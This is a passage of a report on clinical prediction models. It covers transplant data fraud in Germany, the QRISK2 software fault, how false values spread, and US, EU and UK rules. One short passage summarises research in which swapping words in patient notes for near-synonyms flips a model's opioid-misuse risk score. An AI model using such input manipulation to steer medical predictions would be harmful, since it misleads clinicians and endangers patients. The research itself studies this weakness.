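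The methods of manipulation differed by organ. Heart programmes misreported patients' heart failure drugs, because high doses over a long period indicate urgency. Some lung programmes exaggerated how ill a patient was by testing blood from a vein, which contains less oxygen than blood from an artery. Auditors also found original records that someone appeared to have blacked out or altered later. At one lung centre, the original files of several patients had disappeared.

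These audits prove that false data can change who gets an organ, and they show how, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Auditors examined more files wherever the first ones looked suspicious, so they read every liver case in Rostock but only 10% in Berlin. The 19% figure therefore probably overstates the share of all transplants affected. The 23% figure is more reliable because the auditors visited every programme, although they could have missed a programme that cheated rarely if they sampled only a few of its files.

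### Why the surgeon was acquitted

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter and three of bodily harm resulting in death. A regional court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and the Bundesgerichtshof upheld the verdict in 2017. The judges accepted that hospital staff had sent false reports. In six of the eight cases that reached the higher court, the surgeon had arranged for staff to report dialysis that had not taken place.

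To convict, the judges would have needed proof that the surgeon foresaw and accepted the death of a patient who was overtaken on the waiting list and would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver. The surgeon knew that some 400 to 500 people on the list were dying without a timely offer, but claimed to have trusted that patients with high scores would soon receive another offer. The judges accepted this claim. Hospitals often turned livers down, and about 35% of donor livers went through a faster procedure in which a transplant centre chose the recipient itself.

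This uncertainty also limits what the case can show about harm. The surgeon's own patients were in mortal danger and urgently needed transplants, and nobody could establish who would otherwise have received each liver or whether that person died for lack of it.

German law at the time punished breaches of the allocation rules only with fines. Since 2013, anyone who falsifies a patient's condition to gain priority on the list can go to prison for up to two years, according to the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2017). But Verrel, who chairs the association's transplant commission and took part in many of the audits, found that they had led to hardly any criminal consequences. He thinks the acquittal sent manipulating doctors the wrong signal.

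### Controls and later audits

Before the scandal, a single doctor could decide to put a patient on the list. Now a committee that includes doctors not involved in the patient's care decides. Auditors have a mandate to visit every transplant centre at least once every three years, even without suspicion, though they check some programmes only in writing. Staff can also report concerns anonymously to an independent office. According to Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, treating doctors no longer have access to the Eurotransplant database. In most centres, only transplant coordinators now enter the data.

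Violations fell sharply in the next two rounds of audits. Verrel attributes the drop partly to the audits, which seems likely, but the other controls were introduced at about the same time. Some rules also changed. For example, patients who would probably die before completing the six months without alcohol can now get an exception.

The auditors' latest report, the Überwachungskommission and Prüfungskommission's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, covers 58 programmes and 914 patient files. The auditors found no systematic manipulation of patient data. The report's tables show no violations at any hospital, but they count only violations serious enough for the auditors to inform prosecutors. The text describes one heart programme that broke the rules so often and so seriously that it may have gained an unfair advantage.

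Small samples can also miss occasional fraud. In Hannover, the auditors read 21 of 234 liver cases. If 12 of the 234 had contained false data, a random sample of 21 would have missed all 12 about a third of the time.

The scandal may have harmed patients at other hospitals, because organ donation fell in Germany afterwards. The BMJ reported that officials at the organ donation foundation mainly blamed the fraud cases for the fall. Rehsmann notes that a few people instead blamed problems inside hospitals, such as a lack of staff support for organ donation. The timing fits the officials' explanation but doesn't prove it.

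### The QRISK2 fault

In 2016, a software fault gave many patients in England wrong QRISK2 scores, although nobody had falsified anything. The fault was in the version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and general practitioners use it to decide who should be offered preventive treatment.

A record system stores diagnoses as codes, and a risk calculator needs a table that maps each code to its meaning. SystmOne's table contained errors. David Geddes of NHS England told practices in a letter that scores could be wrong when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record, and that this may have affected scores since 2009. The result was correct if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the same facts by hand.

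Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the table had left out one of the codes for diabetes. The record of a patient with that code would correctly show diabetes to any doctor who opened it, but QRISK2 would calculate the risk for someone without the disease. A list of the inputs QRISK2 had used might have exposed the mistake, which supports the debugging argument, but a doctor would still have had to read the list and notice what was missing.

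Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported errors in QRisk2 risk scores. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), said that scores could have been too high or too low, but that the overall risk to patients was low. Some patients may have missed a treatment that would have helped them, while others may have taken a drug they didn't need. The figure of 270,000 is an upper limit on the number of patients affected, not the number harmed, since many of the errors may have been too small to change a decision.

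TPP found the fault in April 2016. According to Management in Practice, the regulator heard of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP then disabled the calculator on the regulator's instructions. Doctors could use the online version, which didn't have the fault. By 9 June, TPP had fixed the built-in calculator, and practices were to contact patients whose scores had been wrong.

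The response took weeks, but the fault may have gone unnoticed for about seven years. Doctors can't easily spot a wrong ten-year risk estimate from experience, because they would have to follow many patients for years to see that the predictions didn't match what happened.

### Correction, error, advocacy and fraud

The same change to a risk score can come from very different conduct.

| Conduct | Is the information true? | What the person intends | Example |
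|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Yes | To make the record accurate | Replacing a mistyped lactate of 3 with the measured 1.3 |
| Error | No | Nothing improper | Swapping two digits in a blood result |
| Advocacy | Yes | To help a patient within the rules | Requesting an exception that the rules allow |
| Fraud | No, and the person knows it | To gain an advantage | Reporting dialysis that never took place |

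A prediction model receives only the new value, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Telling them apart requires the old value, an independent source such as the laboratory report, and some idea of why the person made the change.

The hardest distinction to make is between advocacy and fraud. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that leaving failing kidneys untreated temporarily may be in a patient's interest, because kidney failure greatly improves the chance of a transplant. They also choose when to treat liver tumours so that the number and size stay within the range that earns extra points. Everything they report is true, but the scoring rules have influenced the treatment. Rehsmann describes this as a normal part of transplant medicine.

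In a more suspicious case, a heart centre gave its patients drugs intermittently and defended this as modern treatment. Verrel notes that the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing a patient's urgent status. The auditors also counted dialysis as a violation if the patient hadn't needed it. Comparing only the report with the chart would miss both practices, because the recorded treatment was really given.

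The nurses who adjusted their charting to change a patient's CONCERN score did something milder. They were trying to help, and their entries may all have been true, but they wrote them partly to influence the score.

### Who has a reason to change the data

Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, warned that people may design inputs to get the answer they want from a medical model. In one of their examples, replacing a few words in a patient's notes with near-synonyms changes the predicted risk of opioid misuse from high to low. They argue that medicine is especially vulnerable to such manipulation because so much money depends on decisions about diagnosis and payment, and that doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes with payment in mind.

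The German case supports the general point about incentives, but money seems to have mattered less. The court found no sign that the Göttingen surgeon took improper payments from patients. Zeier mainly blames the organ shortage, but also competition between hospitals, rigid hierarchies and weak controls. A transplant surgeon told Rehsmann that colleagues always asked how many operations a clinic had done and never how many patients had survived.

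MELD's transparency also makes it easier to manipulate. The formula is public and short enough to calculate by hand, so anyone who knows the dialysis rule can work out how much a false report of dialysis would raise a patient's score. A counterfactual explanation gives similar help with a more complex model by showing which changes to the inputs would change the score. But transparency also helped the auditors identify which data to check, and hiding a formula offers limited protection against staff who can see how the score changes with the data they enter.

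Staff on an ordinary ward have different incentives from transplant staff. A nurse who records a falsely low heart rate might avoid an irritating alert, but wouldn't help a patient get a scarce organ. Neither the German audits nor the QRISK2 fault can show how often staff alter data for reasons like avoiding an alert.

### How a wrong value spreads

Some participants in the diabetes experiments feared the consequences of changing medical data directly. Those consequences depend largely on where the wrong value is recorded. A wrong value in the patient's chart can affect their other treatment, whereas colleagues still see the right data if a hospital sends a false report to Eurotransplant but doesn't change its own chart.

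Creatinine is a good example because doctors also use it to choose drug doses. A common formula estimates how much blood a man's kidneys clear each minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kilograms / (72 × creatinine)

For a man of 60 who weighs 72 kilograms, a creatinine of 1.2 gives an estimated creatinine clearance of about 67 millilitres a minute. If someone enters 4.0 in the chart to raise his MELD score, possibly to help him, the estimate drops to 20. A doctor who believed this estimate would reduce the dose of many antibiotics, perhaps to a level too low to clear an infection.

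Other software that reads the record will also use the wrong value. A sepsis model and a kidney warning might both respond to the false 4.0, and a doctor could mistake this for two independent signs of illness. A fault in how software reads the record can also affect several tools, even if the record is right. After the QRISK2 fault, Pulse reported that the regulator was checking whether other SystmOne tools had similar problems.

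Wrong values can also enter the data that developers use to train later models. In an invented example, 200 patients have a true lactate of 3, and 60 of them (30%) develop sepsis. Another 100 patients have a recorded lactate of 3 but a normal true value, and 6 of them develop sepsis. A new model trained on all 300 patients, 66 of whom develop sepsis, estimates a 22% risk for a lactate of 3. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, the model will raise no alert for patients whose lactate really is 3.

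One false record in three is an extreme assumption. With ten false records instead of 100, the figure would be about 29%, and the alert would still appear. Scattered typing errors may therefore do little damage to a large dataset, although each could harm the patient whose record is wrong. A systematic fault is more dangerous because it changes many records in the same direction.

Training data can mislead a later model even when every entry is true. If a model correctly flags a patient as at risk of dying and doctors save the patient, the record shows someone with dangerous test results who survived. A model retrained on many such records may score those results as fairly low risk.

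Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and held the models' sensitivity at 90%, so each model still flagged nine in ten patients who had the event. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it correctly leaves unflagged. It would therefore raise more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

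Using one model could also make another less accurate. After a model for predicting kidney injury had come into use, the researchers built a model to predict death. The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because treating kidney injury had changed which patients died. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about treatment, so they don't predict what will happen at a particular hospital. Still, checking every entry for accuracy would not solve the problem they show. Before retraining a model, a hospital would also need to know which patients were treated because of an earlier prediction.

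## What regulators require

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether a prediction model counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. Excluded software doesn't need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale.

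- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

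The last condition comes close to making the debugging argument law, because it is based on the assumption that a clinician who can see why the software recommends something can judge whether to follow it.

### What the software has to show

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of these conditions. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the conditions in other ways.

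The FDA recommends that, to meet the condition on independent review, developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software's output should show relevant facts about the individual patient and which values are missing or unexpected.

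The developer of the invented sepsis formula would have to list heart rate, lactate and age as inputs, and might add how recent the lactate result must be. A doctor could also read which hospitals supplied the training data and how well the formula worked there. If nobody had measured the patient's lactate, the screen would have to show that.

The FDA expects some account of how the software reached its advice for a given patient, though it doesn't specifically ask for a SHAP chart. One of its examples is a program that reads a patient's record and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly described its purpose and users. The program still does not meet the FDA's standard because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about the data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

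In interviews, clinicians have asked for much of this information, such as whether the patients in the test data resemble their own. It is less certain that the information would help them reject bad advice, since accurate heat maps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from biased models. Those clinicians didn't receive the descriptions of data and testing that the FDA recommends, and these might work better than heat maps.

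The law therefore lets developers avoid an outside review by showing the basis for a recommendation. This is questionable because the explanation may be a weaker safeguard than the review would have been. It is easier to defend for software that matches a patient's diagnosis to a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline.

### Single recommendations and risk scores

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. Developers found this hard to comply with when only one option made medical sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

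This change is smaller than it may seem. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. The agency also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the new guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores, a change that matters more for the models in this report.

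The FDA's examples suggest that the urgency of the decision often determines which scores it will regulate.

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Similar software that it does |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
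| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

CARES-ML is a Singapore model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery. An American version would resemble the transplant planning tool if staff used it well before the operation, so it might not be regulated.

### Urgent alerts and automation bias

The devices the FDA lists include software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alert, and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. It reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A better explanation would not change this, so even the invented formula, which a doctor could calculate by hand, would be a device if a hospital used it for sepsis alerts.

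The FDA also bases this position on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency says the problem gets worse when clinicians have little time to consider other information.

Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer evidence supports the concern, such as the study in Jackson's review in which hurried clinicians relied more on AI.

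Covington raises a more practical complaint, that the FDA still doesn't say when a decision becomes time-critical. One of the FDA's examples uses 24 hours, but another treats a prediction of hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without giving a time frame. A developer whose model predicts deterioration three days ahead would have to guess whether that counts as time-critical.

Covington also notes that the guidance doesn't directly address AI, including chatbots for clinicians. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

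### The rise and removal of federal model cards

A separate rule, HTI-1, introduced the first federal transparency requirements for predictive tools in certified electronic record software, covering the information that comes with those tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the rule, certifies the software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to the US health department (HHS, 2023).

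Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's critical essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known limits, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call this information a model card. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that selected users had to be able to revise the attributes, which would let a hospital update the card after a model changed.

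ONC has now removed these requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5, and released the final version on 26 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the final rule drops both the model cards and the risk management duties for predictive tools.

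ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. Developers broadly welcomed the outcome. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though it was still evaluating the rule.

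A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor models, rather than clinicians. This is a strong reply to the argument that the cards are rarely used, because a purchasing committee might open a card only once and still make a decision that could affect every patient the model later assesses.

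ONC's point about the FDA is stronger for sepsis alerts, which the FDA regards as devices, than for tools that aren't regulated as devices. Nonalgorithmic says that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard for those other tools. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision support tools, but it doesn't ensure that a model predicts well.

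The gap is slightly smaller than this suggests, because a developer who wants to stay outside device regulation still has to let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA's advice on how to do this covers much of what was on the model card. But developers largely judge for themselves whether they have met the condition, and the FDA doesn't review such software before it goes on sale.

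Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their purchase contracts, and voluntary standards may encourage them to. A large hospital group could probably get it, while a small one might have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

Nonalgorithmic also urges hospitals to keep records of when staff override a model, and gives an example from insurance. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. If reviewers overturned only refusals, they reversed 22 of every 38, or about 58%. Without a record, nobody would know how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, though these figures don't prove that the reviewers were right.

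### Agreeing on changes in advance

When a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device, it normally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement is poorly suited to a prediction model that may need retraining every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in an application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make those changes without applying again.

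FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device into three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version. In the third, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

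For example, a hypothetical plan might let the manufacturer of a sepsis model retrain it every six months on each hospital's own patients. The new version would replace the old one only if it had an AUC of at least 0.80 and caught at least 60% of sepsis cases among 2,000 local patients who were not in the training data.

A plan like this would prevent some of the problems in the diabetes steering experiments. It would set the rules for choosing test patients in advance, so nobody could make the model look better by removing difficult ones. If it also limited the number of attempts, nobody could keep retraining the model until one version passed by luck.

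However, a plan can only cover changes that someone foresaw. A doctor who notices a strange pattern in the training data may suggest a good correction that isn't in the plan. The manufacturer could cover some of these corrections by including a general type in the plan, such as removing physically impossible values.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so models that predict sepsis or patient deterioration will usually be high-risk.

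These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Those products include medical devices, so the August 2028 date applies to most clinical prediction models. But systems for triaging emergency patients are on the list of sensitive uses, so the December 2027 date applies to them.

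The duties could also change before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers, the companies that develop and sell a system, to design it so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known risks and the input data it needs. They must also describe any features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't clearly require an explanation of each prediction.

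Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The FDA treats this bias as a reason to regulate software used for urgent decisions, while the EU also expects users to guard against it. How well they can do so is uncertain, because knowing that people over-rely on machines may not help a tired doctor recognise a wrong alert.

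Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, report risks to the provider and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The requirement for authority addresses the problem of hierarchy that staff in Singapore described.

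### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act, so it could apply to emergency triage with an AI system but would not apply to a sepsis alert from an ordinary medical device.

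The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Most clinical models don't make such decisions, because a doctor decides what to do. In 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might make the same argument about a score that largely determines who gets an intensive care bed.

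In a 2025 case about another credit assessment, the court said that handing over a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) could be enough. This kind of explanation is more useful to someone refused credit, who may be able to pay off a debt, than to a patient refused care because of something they can't change, such as age.

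### The UK's approach

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly through its existing device law. Its regulator, the MHRA, has brought together an expert group on explanations in medical AI. In June 2024, the MHRA also joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing transparency principles for machine-learning devices.

Those principles distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency means communicating appropriate information about a device, including its purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A developer could therefore be transparent about a model that nobody can fully explain, by reporting how it was tested and where it fails. Neither the principles nor an expert group's advice creates a legal duty to show clinicians an explanation.

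### Changing patient data

The rules above mostly concern the model. Older privacy laws govern the patient's record, and they apply whether or not a model uses it.

In the United States, the main law protecting health information is HIPAA. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to have policies that protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction. Hospitals must also have audit controls that record activity in their systems and let staff examine it. If someone changed a lactate result from 3 to 1.3, a good log would show both values, who made the change and when.

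The log can't show which value the laboratory measured. HIPAA defines integrity as information not having been altered or destroyed "in an unauthorized manner", so information can meet the definition and still be false. A nurse with permission to record vital signs can enter a false heart rate, and the software will record it as an ordinary entry by an authorised user.

HTI-5 could have weakened the software side of these protections. The proposed rule, published on GovInfo, would have removed certification requirements for audit reports, tamper resistance and amendments to records. ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 requirements, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule removed 14. Pennic says that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, which suggests that these protections survived. Without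 them, hospitals would still have had to comply with HIPAA, but might have found it harder to tell whether a product could help them do so.

HIPAA also lets patients ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond, and can refuse if the information is accurate and complete. If it agrees, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment, but it doesn't have to erase the old entry. Keeping the old entry helps anyone who later needs to know what information a doctor or model had at the time.

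GDPR goes further by making accuracy itself a duty. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, and patients can demand a correction. A false report of dialysis would breach this duty even if an authorised doctor entered it. A wrong risk score about an identifiable patient is also personal data, so the duty could apply to a fault like the one in QRISK2, which produced wrong scores from correct records.

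Correcting data sometimes means adding to it rather than deleting it. The UK's data protection regulator gives the example of a diagnosis that later proves wrong. The record should probably show both the first diagnosis and the later finding, since the doctor did make that diagnosis and may have treated the patient for it.

Under GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A hospital that corrects a wrong creatinine of 4.0 would have to tell another hospital that received it. The law is less clear about a model already trained on the wrong value, because correcting the record doesn't change the model.

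### A hospital that retrains a purchased model

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model and gives its doctors a dashboard like the one in the diabetes experiments. The doctors decide that patients over 80 are outliers, remove them from a copy of the training data, retrain the model and start using the new version on every ward.

In the United States, the FDA would regard the sepsis alert as a device. If the vendor has an authorised change control plan that covers retraining by hospitals, the doctors would have to stay within it. The FDA seems unlikely to authorise a plan that allowed them to remove any age group they liked. Without a plan, the hospital's position is less clear. The FDA doesn't require licensed practitioners to register as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for their own practice, but a model that runs across a whole hospital may not qualify for that exemption.

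The federal rule against discrimination covers age, so the hospital would also have to consider whether the new model harms older patients, which it may well do. The vendor's model card would no longer describe the model accurately. From 28 December, the federal certification rules won't require anyone to provide or update a model card.

HIPAA's integrity rule would be a smaller obstacle. The doctors filtered a copy of the data, so the patients' charts are unchanged. If the copy contains identifiable information, the hospital must still protect it and control who can use it.

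In the EU, the main question would be whether the doctors had made a "substantial modification", which the AI Act defines as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Removing the oldest patients probably qualifies, since the Act has requirements for representative training data and accuracy. Article 25 would then make the hospital the provider of the modified system.

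The hospital would need a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system and a new assessment of the model. The original vendor would no longer count as the provider of that version, though it would normally have to give the hospital information and technical help. Few hospitals could take on these duties just to make a quick change through a dashboard. If the vendor had planned and assessed this kind of retraining in advance, the hospital could remain a deployer.

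Other adjustments to the same model have much lighter consequences.

| What the doctors do | Does it change the model? | What the law mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Override one alert | No | In the EU, the provider must make this possible |
| Correct a mistyped lactate | No | An accurate, traceable record |
| Raise the alert threshold within the vendor's limits | No, but it changes the alerts for every patient | Following the instructions and monitoring the effect |
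| Retrain on data they have filtered | Yes | Staying within a plan, or taking on a provider's duties in the EU |

Regulators generally require more for changes that affect more patients, which seems right. But raising the alert threshold from 25% to 40% may count as ordinary use if the vendor's instructions allow it, even though it could stop as many useful alerts as retraining the model badly.

### A separate framework for academic hospitals

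The hospital in this example bought its model, but many academic medical centres build their own. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for models that these centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

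There is a good case for regulating models that centres develop themselves differently from commercial ones. A centre can train a model on the kind of patients it will be used for, monitor the results and change the model quickly when something goes wrong. The approval process for commercial models could make this too slow or expensive, especially for a model that only one hospital uses.

But the people who check such a model may work beside the people who built it, and a hospital proud of its own research may be slow to admit that the model has failed. The German transplant scandal showed that hospitals don't always police themselves well, although it involved false data rather than faulty models. A lighter process would therefore still need some outside inspection. It would also need rules for when a centre shares its model with another hospital.

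## Safeguards inside hospitals

The law leaves much of the daily checking of a prediction model to the hospital that uses it. In September 2025, two American organisations published joint advice on how to do this: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, the reporting of safety events, bias and training.

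In May 2026, CHAI (2026) followed this with eight more detailed playbooks. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate a week later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* points out that the certificate covers the organisation, not its individual AI tools, so a certified hospital could still use a poor sepsis model. All of this is expert advice drawn from workshops and earlier frameworks, not from trials comparing hospitals that follow it with hospitals that don't.

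### Testing a model on local patients

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a model and whether they will test or tune it on patients like the hospital's own. Local testing matters because a model can perform poorly at a particular hospital. For example, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two in three patients with sepsis at Michigan Medicine.

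UW Health in Wisconsin reviews predictive models using a two-part form, described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). Whoever requests a model answers some basic questions, and a central committee then decides whether to set up a smaller group to complete the form. The group tests the model on UW Health's own data, has clinicians review the results, and considers how many alarms the model would cause as well as how many cases it would catch.

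By 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had stopped one model before use because it performed poorly. That case is modest evidence that local testing can keep a bad model out of use. Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may not know about some models, especially those built into larger products that vendors don't market as algorithms.

Duke Health in North Carolina has a similar group, ABCDS Oversight, which reviews, approves and manages prediction models meant for patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* lists silent evaluation as one of the four phases of this oversight. In this phase, a model makes predictions about current patients before clinicians start using them. This can reveal faults that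 a test on old records would miss, such as a blood result that reaches the live system three hours late.

Silent evaluation can take months. If a hospital has 1,000 stays a month and 3% involve sepsis, collecting 100 sepsis cases takes more than three months.

A federal survey shows how common local checks are. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The figures below cover only those hospitals.

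| What the hospital evaluated | For at least a few models | For all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% |

A much lower figure has also been widely reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* says that 61% of hospitals using such models tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% tested for bias. These 2023 survey figures are close to the shares that evaluated all or most of their models that year (63% and 44%), so most of the apparent jump from 61% to 82% seems to come from a difference in counting.

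The survey doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, and only about half of the hospitals replied. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, even though the person answering was typically the chief information officer, who should know this.

### Owners and training

At Duke, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who both join the investigation when a safety report involves their tool (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). Staff file the report in the usual system and mark it with an AI flag, so they don't have to learn a separate procedure.

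Naming individual owners may help because responsibility is often shared among several groups. In the federal survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter listed four. Several groups may catch more faults than one, but each may assume that another has done the evaluation. Joyce and colleagues add that a hospital must name a new owner when the current one changes jobs.

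These reviews take staff time. Bryan Health, another health system, has five working groups, each with its own 12-question assessment, so a full review involves 60 questions. A central group first decides which tools need review by all five groups.

The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend training staff for their roles and telling them about each tool's limits. Two-thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment didn't know that AI could be systematically biased, which is a clear gap for training to fill. The experiment didn't test whether a training session would make them better at rejecting biased advice. Training 2,000 nurses for an hour each would take about as many hours as one full-time employee works in a year.

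### What to show besides explanations

A clinician deciding whether to rely on a prediction may care more about how often similar predictions have been right than about the reasons for it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) argues this to physicians, using an experiment with 272 people. Participants made better decisions when they saw the AI's record on similar cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

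The participants in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and their average age was 37. Their task, which took about 15 minutes, was to guess whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time, with different information about its reliability:

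- nothing more than the prediction
- a statement before the task that the model was 80% accurate
- the model's confidence in each prediction
- the model's accuracy for similar people, along with its overall accuracy

The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a decision tree to group people by how often the model was right about them. Participants practised on ten cases and then did 40 for a bonus. After every case, they learned whether they had been right.

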